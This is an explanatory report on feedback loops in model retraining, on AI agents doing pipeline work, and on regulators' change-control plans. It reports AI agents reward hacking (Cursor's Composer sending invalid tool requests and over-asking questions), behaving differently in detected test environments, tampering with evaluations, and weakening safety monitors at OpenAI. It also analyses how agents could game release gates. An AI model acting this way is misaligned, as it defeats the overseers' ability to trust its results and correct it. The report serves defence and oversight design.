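The first route is the missing label. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that it also affects banks that refuse to open suspicious accounts. Leaving such cases out of the training data doesn't solve the problem. If the issuer left out its blocked payments, it would lose 1,400 of its 2,000 daily examples of fraud, including the most recognisable ones, and the next model might stop blocking them. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) points out that insurers usually investigate only the claims with the highest scores, so they learn nothing about fraud that the model scores low.

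People can also act on a prediction and change the outcome. If a card issuer texts a customer a warning and the customer cancels the payment, no fraud is recorded, and a correct alarm looks like a false one. SPARRA, a tool used by Scotland's health service, predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that while researchers were developing the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) showed that a replacement score fitted without accounting for such actions gives the wrong probabilities. Its performance in practice can get worse even if the fitting method improves.

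A team may reuse a model's outputs as labels or training examples because human labels are expensive. It may also train a model on rewards, such as whether a user kept the model's answer, and the model may learn to get the reward without doing the task.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds loops in which people adapt to a model's decisions, as card thieves do. Several loops can operate in one pipeline.

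### When errors settle and when they keep growing

A simple equation describes how wrong labels build up. Let e(t) be the share of labels that are wrong in retraining cycle t. Each cycle adds fresh errors, b, and carries over a share, a, of the previous cycle's errors:

e(t+1) = b + a × e(t)

If a is below 1, the errors settle at b/(1 − a), the level where each cycle adds as many errors as it removes. The next table starts with no wrong labels and sets b at 1%.

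| Carried-over share, a | After 5 cycles | After 20 cycles | After 52 cycles | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 20% | 52% | Keeps growing |
| 1.1 | 6.1% | 57% | All labels wrong | Keeps growing |

The carried-over share can exceed 1 if one wrong label leads the next model to make several similar mistakes. The share of wrong labels can't pass 100%, but the model would be useless long before then. Even with a carried-over share of 0.9, the share of wrong labels never rises by more than one percentage point in a cycle, so a comparison with last week's model would show little change.

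Hardt (2026) derived an equation of the same form for a model's predictions in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. The average outcome is αf* + βf, where f* is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, f is the model's prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two effects. Repeated retraining converges if β is between −1 and 1. Penalising large predictions with strength δ reduces the feedback to β/(1 + δ), so it can stabilise retraining that would otherwise diverge.

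Hardt's result is a good reason not to assume that every strong feedback loop ruins the model. Even if clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated training can eventually rank items by quality. But it recovers only the ranking, and the issuer also needs accurate scores because it blocks payments above a fixed score. The result also assumes that every kind of case keeps producing outcomes, which isn't true of blocked payments.

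The issuer can estimate the strength of the feedback from two retraining runs by scoring the same stored payments with three successive models. If the scores moved by ten points between the first and second models, and by another nine in the same direction between the second and third, β would be about 0.9. This requires neither true labels nor waiting for the loop to settle, but it works only if nothing else changed between the runs. Random differences between training runs would also make the estimate too low. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) provides an estimator for limited data, with confidence intervals that account for errors carried from one model to the next. In its two practical examples, feedback was fairly mild and the correction made little difference. When feedback was strong, uncorrected intervals missed the true value too often.

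### Simulations with hospital records

Most of the evidence comes from simulations on old hospital records, where researchers know what happened without the model. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used about 31,000 intensive-care stays, roughly 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that if a model wrongly predicted a death, doctors might switch the patient to palliative care and the patient would then die, so the records would show the false alarm as a correct prediction.

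Researchers updated a simple model up to 50 times on labels that its own predictions had affected. Its false positive rate, the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die, began at 20% and kept rising. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives, stayed stable. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a team monitoring it alone would have missed the rise in false positives. In another test, a model that nobody updated after 1997 did worse than one updated every year on clean labels, but better than one updated every year on affected labels.

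In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) then studied what makes the decline faster. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a wrong label. With 10% mortality and a 20% false positive rate, about 18% of the first batch of new labels would be wrong. Large neural networks declined faster than a simple model because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. The usual way of choosing the alarm threshold gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold that kept it to 9% was slightly worse at first but gave a better model on average after a few years of updates.

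On a dataset for predicting people's incomes, frequent updates did no extra harm if the model kept all its earlier training data, but much more harm if it trained only on a recent window. This conflicts with the usual advice to favour recent data when the world is changing. The three automatic methods the researchers tested for finding the wrong labels did poorly, and none beat chance on a credit-risk dataset. The researchers also warned that a silent trial, the hospital version of a shadow run, can't reveal the problem, because doctors don't see the predictions.

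In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) studied how a model's correct alarms can affect later models. If a model recognises a dangerous pattern and doctors save the patient, the records link that pattern with survival. The next model trained on those records therefore learns that the pattern is less dangerous than it is.

The study used records of 130,000 patients. In the retraining experiment, the researchers divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period and simulated its use in the next. They changed the recorded outcome for a set share of its correct alarms, as if those alarms had saved the patient, then retrained it. Even at a share of 5%, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to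 0.27. The decline levelled off after two or three rounds, as it would in the equation when *a* is below 1.

One model's effects can also make another model less accurate. I.M. Matters (2023), citing the published version of the study, reports that using a model for kidney injury reduced the specificity of a later model for predicting deaths by 8% to 15%.

These losses are surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes. One reason may be that the simulation also assumed some neglect, by changing the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly considered safe. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in a more realistic simulation of CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and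 reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm, and then simulated retraining with similar rates. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up, so a hospital that accepted each one could have a poor model after ten retrainings.

### Models that learn from generated data

A feedback loop can make one kind of error more common even while average accuracy rises. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) trained an image classifier on 50,000 images, then added more over 90 rounds to reach 500,000. The model labelled 50% of the new images in one setting and 80% in another. The extra data raised its accuracy by 2.4% and 1.6% respectively, but the model also labelled a growing share of images as dogs, and this bias grew faster when it labelled more of the new images.

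Models that generate text or images can progressively lose quality and variety as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones, a problem called model collapse. In the best-known experiments, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024, models gradually lost information about the original data. According to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), the end result is repetitive and often meaningless output.

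Rare material disappears first. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of real text, and a model writes 1,000 words for its successor to learn from, there is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear, in which case the successor can't learn it.

Other researchers replied that this happens only if generated data replace the real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is unavoidable with full replacement, but finds a different outcome when even 1% of the data are real. The equation for wrong labels shows why. With full replacement, each generation inherits all of the previous generation's error and adds some of its own, so a is 1. If 10% of the data are fresh and real, a is 0.9, and the error settles at ten times b. With 1% real data, it settles at 100 times b, so the error stops growing but may still be large enough to make the model bad.

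Part of the dispute is therefore about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By this definition, a model can still collapse even when real data stops its errors from growing without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

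Researchers also disagree about whether keeping the original data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which keeping all earlier data stopped the error of a simple regression from growing without limit, and another arguing that this only delays collapse. Hardt's equations support adding fresh real data in every round. If 10% of each new training set is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, half of any initial error disappears in about seven rounds. If the team also keeps all the old generated data, halving the error takes roughly 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

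Nobody has settled how much real data is enough. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) show in *Preventing Model Collapse* that an earlier minimum can be meaningless for models with very many possible outputs, and they derive a different one. The card issuer would face the same question if it generated artificial frauds to add to its few real ones.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to earn more reward. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company described the method in March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

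Each cycle collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from users' work with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model, and the new version must then pass a set of tests. The short cycle gives some protection, because the model being trained is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. Users usually react within an hour, so the label delay is far shorter than the issuer's 30 days.

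Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These are useful gains for a product with many users, but Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions the model was trained to improve, so they are weak evidence about anything the rewards don't measure.

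Composer exploited its rewards in two ways. One involved the tools it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had written an invalid tool request. If a success scores +1 and a failure −1, trying a task with a 30% success rate scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Composer therefore learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. As with the issuer's missing labels, the pipeline had discarded the examples that would have corrected the model.

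The second exploit was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the code that Composer edited, and Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Questions are helpful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

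Cursor argues that cheating is riskier for the company in this kind of training but harder for the model to get away with, because real users want their work done. "Each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", its researchers write. The argument has some merit, since simulated tasks have no users to complain and models can learn tricks that work only in simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake and then behaves differently. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the later Composer 2.5 found new ways to cheat on artificial training tasks.

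But the two examples don't show users exposing the exploits. Users' reactions to the broken requests never reached the training program, and Cursor credits monitoring with catching the fall in editing. The researchers' argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and it didn't in either case. Users can even reward a fault, as they did when they gave GPT-4o's flattery a thumbs-up, and anyone who gives up on the product stops providing feedback. Real users make some kinds of cheating harder, but Cursor still needs people to track behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. At the full retraining speed, a fault that takes a week to notice would persist through more than 30 versions.

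### What it costs to break the loop

The most direct remedy for missing labels is to approve a small random sample of the payments the model would block. If the issuer approves 1% of them, about 64 payments a day go through and eventually get unbiased labels. About 14 will be fraudulent, costing EUR 1,400. The issuer also avoids about 50 wrongful blocks, saving EUR 250, so the net cost is EUR 1,150 a day, or about EUR 420,000 a year. That is worth paying if it prevents a drop of more than about 0.6 percentage points in the share of fraud the model blocks.

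In training, each exception counts 100 times because it represents itself and 99 similar payments that the software blocked. The issuer can then leave the blocked payments out of the training data, so the old model's decisions no longer serve as labels. The issuer can estimate the share of blocks that are justified to within about ten percentage points from one day's exceptions, and to within about two from a month's.

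The issuer can reduce the fraud cost of exploration by randomly approving fewer would-be blocks where mistakes are expensive. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests concentrating exploration on payments where the expected cost is low or the model is uncertain. Suppose the largest tenth of would-be blocks accounts for half the fraud losses. Cutting their chance of approval from 1% to 0.1% would lower the fraud cost by 45% and lose only 9% of the labels. The software has to record each payment's chance of approval so that training can weight the payment correctly, and every group should have some chance of approval. The software should also make the random choice only once per card, or a thief could retry a blocked payment until it went through.

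Fraud investigators can use the same idea. Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. In their simulations, this method learned the true pattern of fraud, while always choosing the claims with the highest predicted chance could fail to learn it. The drawback is that investigators spend some of their time on less suspicious claims. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) argues that choosing entirely at random would be impractical for any real card-fraud team.

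Hospitals have fewer options. Adam and colleagues judged in 2020 that clinicians wouldn't accept random decisions. In their 2022 tests on intensive-care data, the best remedy was to remove every patient the model flagged from the retraining data, but this also removes many of the sickest patients, whom the next model most needs to learn from. Vaid and colleagues found that such removals only partly restored performance. They recommend recording how and when staff act on predictions, since a hospital without those records can't tell which outcomes the model affected.

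**Fixed reference sets.** The issuer also needs test data that its models can't influence. It could set aside one month's exceptions, about 1,900 payments with 420 frauds, and a sample of approved payments that investigators have checked. It then couldn't train on those exceptions, whose labels cost about EUR 34,500 to collect. The set will age, and a new model may score worse on it only because it contains a trick that thieves no longer use. The issuer should add a new set every few months and keep the earlier ones for comparison.

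**Older models.** Comparing the current model with one several generations old can reveal a decline that weekly comparisons miss. Based on the issuer's staleness figure, a model from 26 weeks ago should cost about EUR 7,300 a day more than a new one, equivalent to 73 extra missed frauds. The issuer can run both models on the same recent payments and compare their results using the verified labels. If the old model is only slightly worse, retraining is probably adding errors almost as fast as it removes staleness. If the old model is better, the issuer should stop retraining until engineers find out why. The comparison requires a second shadow run, and engineers have to keep the old model's inputs available in their original form.

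## Handing pipeline work to AI agents

Engineers spend time keeping old models running and maintaining reference sets, and AI agents can now do some of that work. Agents differ from scripts mainly in how they respond to situations nobody planned for. If a data supplier renames the column "amount", a script that expects the old name stops, and the card issuer has to wait for an engineer. An agent can read the error message, find the renamed column, correct the code and finish the run.

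The same flexibility lets an agent do things that nobody specified. If the new column held cents instead of euros, an agent that looked only at its name could put amounts 100 times too large into the training data. An agent told to produce a model that passes the gate could train 20 versions and submit whichever one passes. If all 20 are bad and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This would break no rule, and each training run would look normal in the log.

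An engineer can read a script to find out what it will do, but an agent's possible actions depend on its permissions. The issuer should therefore list the files each agent can change, the data it can read and the programs it can run.

### How often agents finish the work

OpenAI has estimated how often coding agents succeed at the tasks its research staff give them. It published its first figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The next table shows the November figures, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures count only tasks that agents finished without human help, and the hours are estimates of how long a person would need.

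| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | Not given | 25%, August to mid-October |

The gap between the last two rows is a good reason to score pipeline tasks separately. One possible explanation is that trouble in a training run shows up in numbers the agent can read, while serving code has to fit a large existing system. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tested agents on changes to existing software. The best model scored 45.5%, which is a weighted quality score, not a success rate. *FrontierCode 2.0* also reports that models struggle to respect unwritten constraints.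 Pipelines have many of these, such as the rule that an input must be available at the moment of payment.

Agents often need human help to succeed. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months involved at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI also still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

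Anthropic describes a similar division of work. In an example from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

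### Why the success rates are uncertain

OpenAI can't run every task twice to compare performance, so it used an AI agent to classify past sessions as successes or failures. The September figures left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the agent can classify 600 of 1,000 sessions and rates 46% of them as successes. If only 20% of the other 400 succeeded, the success rate for all 1,000 is about 36%. The classifier may also miss the same mistakes as the agent whose work it grades.

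OpenAI used an updated method in November and warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. A shift toward easier tasks could explain a large part of the improvement. Suppose agents always complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy tasks to 72%, the success rate doubles to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved.

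The success rate can also understate how much agents have improved, if people give them harder work as they get better. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's coding agent at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The card issuer can avoid both biases by keeping a fixed set of its own past tasks and giving them to each new agent.

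An agent that often fails can still save money if its failures are easy to recognise. Suppose a three-hour task costs EUR 600 in labour, an agent's attempt costs EUR 50 and checking it costs EUR 100. If the attempt fails, an engineer does the task from the start. At a 46% success rate, the average cost is 150 + 0.54 × 600, or EUR 474, so the agent saves EUR 126. At 79% it saves EUR 324, and at 25% it saves nothing. This assumes that the check finds every failure, which is much more likely for a report on a training run than for a change to the fraud model's inputs.

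### Judging which work is worth doing

In interviews that The Rundown AI summarised, OpenAI's researchers still criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or careless machine-made work. They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

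These are opinions, and they don't measure how often agents choose badly. Poor judgement matters more for open questions, such as whether to build a separate model for foreign payments, than for decisions the issuer can check against data, such as whether a new model blocks more fraud.

### Seven degrees of human intervention

A team that splits decisions between people and agents needs to know where human intervention helps most. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven arrangements for human input. Their system is a chain of 23 stages in which agents choose a hypothesis, write and run an experiment, and write a paper about it. They ran each arrangement on the same ten machine-learning topics, and arrangements with human input at the same stage received the same input there. They scored each paper from 1 to 10 and counted 5 or higher as acceptable.

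| Arrangement | When a person steps in | Valid papers | Average score | Acceptable papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final review | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypothesis, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final review | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
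| CoPilot | Six important decisions, early and late | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | The end of every phase | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot did best, and approving every stage was hardly better than approving three. Liu and colleagues report that 87.5% of CoPilot's papers were acceptable, but that figure excludes the two topics on which it produced no valid paper. The figure for all ten topics is 70%.

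Early and late human interventions fixed different problems. Before one experiment, human input cut an unworkable plan of 240 combinations to 60. Late intervention made the papers' claims match their results, but it couldn't supply evidence the experiments hadn't produced.

On one topic, the agents were supposed to compare eight ways of testing a model. In the fully automatic run, all eight gave identical results, with a bias of exactly zero. The software's check on the numbers passed because the zeros were real measurements. In the CoPilot run, a person told the system to check whether the methods gave different results, and it produced a usable comparison.

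The experiment is too small to show that CoPilot's six decisions are the right ones. Each arrangement had one run per topic, and the difference between seven acceptable papers and five could easily be chance. The gap in average scores is larger, at 2.16 points on matched topics, but the explanation for it is weak. Liu and colleagues say that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information", but a plain approval should leave the work unchanged, so it isn't clear why it would make a paper worse. The paper also gives two different counts of interventions for each arrangement (six and 19 for CoPilot, 23 and 29 for Step-by-Step), so it's unclear how much human effort CoPilot saved.

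Chance strongly affected the results of each run. In a separate test, the researchers ran Full-Auto three times per topic and kept the best paper. These papers averaged 5.62, higher than Step-by-Step's score, although only three of the ten were acceptable. Human input also made less difference when a language model graded only the experiments, on 25 topics. CoPilot scored 0.648 and Full-Auto 0.596, while two competing systems built on the same model scored 0.511 and 0.419.

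The system also has a SmartPause feature that decides when to ask the researcher for help. It pauses more at stages where the researcher has often overruled it and less where the researcher usually approves. The card issuer should be careful with such a rule, because a tired reviewer who approves everything would cause the software to stop pausing. Planting faults in the work would show whether the reviewer was actually checking it.

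### Agents that repair pipelines

Repairing a broken pipeline suits an agent because the cause is often several stages away from the symptom. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight steps: detect the fault, sort it by type and urgency, diagnose it, plan a repair, get approval, carry it out, verify the recovery, and record what happened. The paper proposes fixed rules for known faults and an agent only when the diagnosis depends on context. If a job runs out of memory, for example, a rule can restart it on a larger machine. An agent would be more useful if a supplier had changed what a column means.

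Eshun and colleagues compared eight commercial products using the vendors' documentation, without testing them. The products that repair the most by themselves also need the most control over a company's systems. Databricks' Genie ZeroOps, which was still in preview, can trace a fault back through the data, try a fix on a copy and apply it once a user approves, but only for work that runs on Databricks. Monte Carlo's product is strong at detecting bad data but leaves most repairs to people. Eshun and colleagues also proposed a cheaper design built from open-source tools, with approval gates, which they didn't test either.

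There is some evidence that automatic repair keeps work moving. When Liu and colleagues removed the self-repair function from their research system, it finished papers on six topics instead of ten, even with three attempts at each. At OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But neither result shows how often the repairs were correct. An agent could fill in missing refund histories with zeros, and the pipeline would run to the end with bad data.

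The issuer can measure this by planting known faults in a copy of its pipeline and comparing the repaired data with the correct version. It should count how often the agent fixes the fault, stops and asks for help, or finishes with wrong data. Suppose the agent fixes 40 of 50 faults a year, asks for help with seven or eight, and gets two or three wrong. If each correct repair saves EUR 600, the agent saves EUR 24,000 a year. Wrong repairs would cancel out that saving if they cost more than about EUR 9,600 each, and a fault like the missing refund histories costs EUR 40,000 a day. Having an engineer spend half an hour reviewing each proposed repair would cost only about EUR 4,250 a year.

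### When one model writes, tests and approves

The issuer might try to save even that half-hour by having a second agent approve the repairs. Suppose two checks each catch 90% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10%, or 1%, of faulty changes pass both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% pass both, and the second check is useless. Between these extremes, the share that passes is

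0.01 + 0.09 × r

where r is the correlation between the two checks' misses. With r at 0.3, 3.7% of faulty changes get through, almost four times as many as with independent checks.

Two checks can be correlated even if they never exchange information. Suppose 10% of faults are unusual, and each check misses 82% of the unusual ones but only 2% of the rest. Each check catches 90% of all faults, but both miss 6.8% of them (0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02²) because the same faults are hard for both.

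Ghanem applies this reasoning to the agent that writes the code as well as the one that checks it. Let b be the chance that the writer makes a mistake in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Then

share of work with an undetected mistake = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the writer tends to make mistakes in the situations where the checker tends to miss them. This is likely when one model does both jobs. If the model treats refund histories as available at the time of payment when they aren't, it may write a feature that needs them, write a test that supplies them, and then miss the error in review.

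Ghanem cites research in which models favoured their own work when grading, and a study in which models' errors became more alike as the models improved. But nobody has directly measured whether models that write, defend and attack software all fail together. Some of the figures above also rely on models assessing their own work. Anthropic based its estimate that Claude led 26% of the work on about 15,000 tasks. Claude both studied how those tasks were done and rated how automated they were, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

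A second opinion can also come from software. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems had to find and repair security flaws without human help. Ghanem reports that the finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws, produced accepted repairs for 68% of those, and discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. Mathematical proofs and programs that follow fixed rules can provide independent checks for the kinds of fault they cover. A model from another company may help less than expected, because companies train on much of the same public code.

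A short program that compares live inputs with stored ones would probably protect the issuer more than adding a third AI reviewer. It would catch the missing refund histories regardless of what the agents had assumed about them.

### Agents that cheat and the cost of stopping them

Agents that work together could also copy one another's bad habits. For example, the training agent might find a way to score well without doing the task properly, and describe it in a log that the testing agent reads. The testing agent may then treat the trick as acceptable in its own work.

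This would make a chain of agents much less safe than one would expect from their separate records. If a training agent and a testing agent each cheated on 2% of tasks independently, both would cheat on one task in 2,500. If the testing agent instead cheated on 40% of the tasks on which the training agent had cheated, both would cheat on one task in 125. The issuer should therefore keep the two agents' logs and messages apart. If engineers catch an agent cheating, they should also remove any record of it from what other agents will read.

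In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that some of its agents had interfered with evaluations and compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended the monitoring. Teams also had to rebuild their workflows. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for experiments on Astra, OpenAI's newest class of models, went to testing the safety and security improvements.

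Computers can be used for other work while a model is paused. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra again because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra's share of computing power fell by 59.2%, but work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. The computing time Astra lost therefore overstates the disruption caused by the restriction, though it also leaves out the work of the engineers who have to repair the system.

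The card issuer could afford a similar pause. Skipping two weekly training runs would add about EUR 5,900 to its losses from staleness and save EUR 4,000 in training, a net cost of roughly EUR 1,900. It should be much more willing to stop its agents while engineers look for the cause than to let them keep running.

### Who may change the tests

The safest rule is that an agent should not be able to change any test of its own work, including the test data, the pass mark, the scoring code and the monitoring after release. The agent may propose a change, but a named person decides whether to make it, for the reasons found in scoring the issuer's decisions. Software permissions should enforce this rule, because an instruction in a prompt relies on the agent to obey it.

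Liu and colleagues built a research system in which agents could read the program that measured their results but couldn't alter it, and a separate record held every number that an experiment had produced. When the researchers removed the check against that record, the number of acceptable papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

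Monitoring can't fully replace such limits. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI incident report from October 2026 describes two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority reach a person. People would probably miss a serious case that the software ranked too low.

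The strongest argument against the rule is that tests are often wrong or out of date, and agents are well placed to notice. If agents proposed ten changes a week and each took an engineer half an hour to review, the reviews would cost the issuer EUR 52,000 a year. The engineer might also start approving changes without much thought, as people who review frequent requests tend to do.

A compromise is to let agents add tests freely but not remove or loosen them. The only mistake an extra test can cause is blocking a good release, which costs less than releasing a bad model. But if agents added 20 independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of rejecting a good model, about 40% of good releases would fail at least one. At EUR 2,000 for each wrongly rejected model, that would cost about EUR 41,000 a year. New tests should therefore run for a trial period, in which they report failures but can't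 block releases, before an engineer decides which ones to keep.

Locking the tests also doesn't stop an agent from training models until a bad one passes by chance. The agent that trained 20 models never changed the gate, but it had a 64% chance of getting a bad one through. The issuer can limit the number of attempts, or test the chosen model again on data the agent has never used. If a bad model has the same 5% chance of passing the second test, the agent's chance of getting one through both tests falls to about 3%.

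## What regulators let developers change without new approval

A company can decide what its AI agents may change, but in some industries the law also limits what the company may change. Regulators examine one version of a model before approving it, and retraining produces a different version. As *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out, evidence for one version doesn't automatically support a modified one.

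Approving every version separately would be slow. Suppose the card issuer needed a regulator's approval for each weekly model, and each approval took 90 days. Even if the regulator handled the applications in parallel, every model would be 90 days old at release. That would add EUR 3,600 to each day's loss, or about EUR 1.3 million a year. But if only the first version needed approval, the model could end up very different from the one the regulator examined. The usual compromise is for the regulator and developer to agree in advance which changes need no new approval.

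### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such an agreement a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It asks for the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version:

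- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether software or people will put it into service.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The 2024 text recommends a small number of specific changes. Changes that can qualify include retraining on new data from the same kinds of patient and image, supporting another make of scanner and, in some cases, adding a new input such as the patient's age.

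The manufacturer tests each new version on data it hasn't used for training, generally from different hospitals, against pass marks fixed in advance. It compares the new version with the latest one, and also with the original device to guard against a slow decline. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it should record the failure and keep that version out of service.

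A new purpose falls outside the plan, and so do most changes to the conditions or patients the device is for. A listed change also falls outside if the manufacturer doesn't make it the way the plan describes. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains ventilator software for a group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different method of establishing the right answers, so it needs a new authorisation. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

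The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan is, and a company that departs from its plan may lose permission to sell the device. The FDA will consider plans that let software install new versions by itself, and suggests that such plans set clear boundaries. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

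### Retraining an image-reading device

Another of the FDA's examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the developer retrain the software to catch more misplaced tubes.

Suppose the original version catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the manufacturer retrains it every six months. The plan allows a new version only if the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate lies entirely above 85%. A version that catches 360 of 400 misplaced tubes passes, because its interval is about 87% to 93%. One that catches 90 of 100 has the same 90% catch rate but fails, because the smaller sample widens the interval to about 83% to 94%. The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that flagged every X-ray would catch every misplaced tube.

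If the manufacturer then trained the software to spot collapsed lungs on the same X-rays, it would need a new authorisation, no matter how well the new function did in tests.

Fibresolve, a device that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a disease that scars the lungs), has already gone through one planned change. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version when any of these is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The share of fibrosis cases the software identified rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the share of other patients it correctly ruled out rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both differences could be due to chance.

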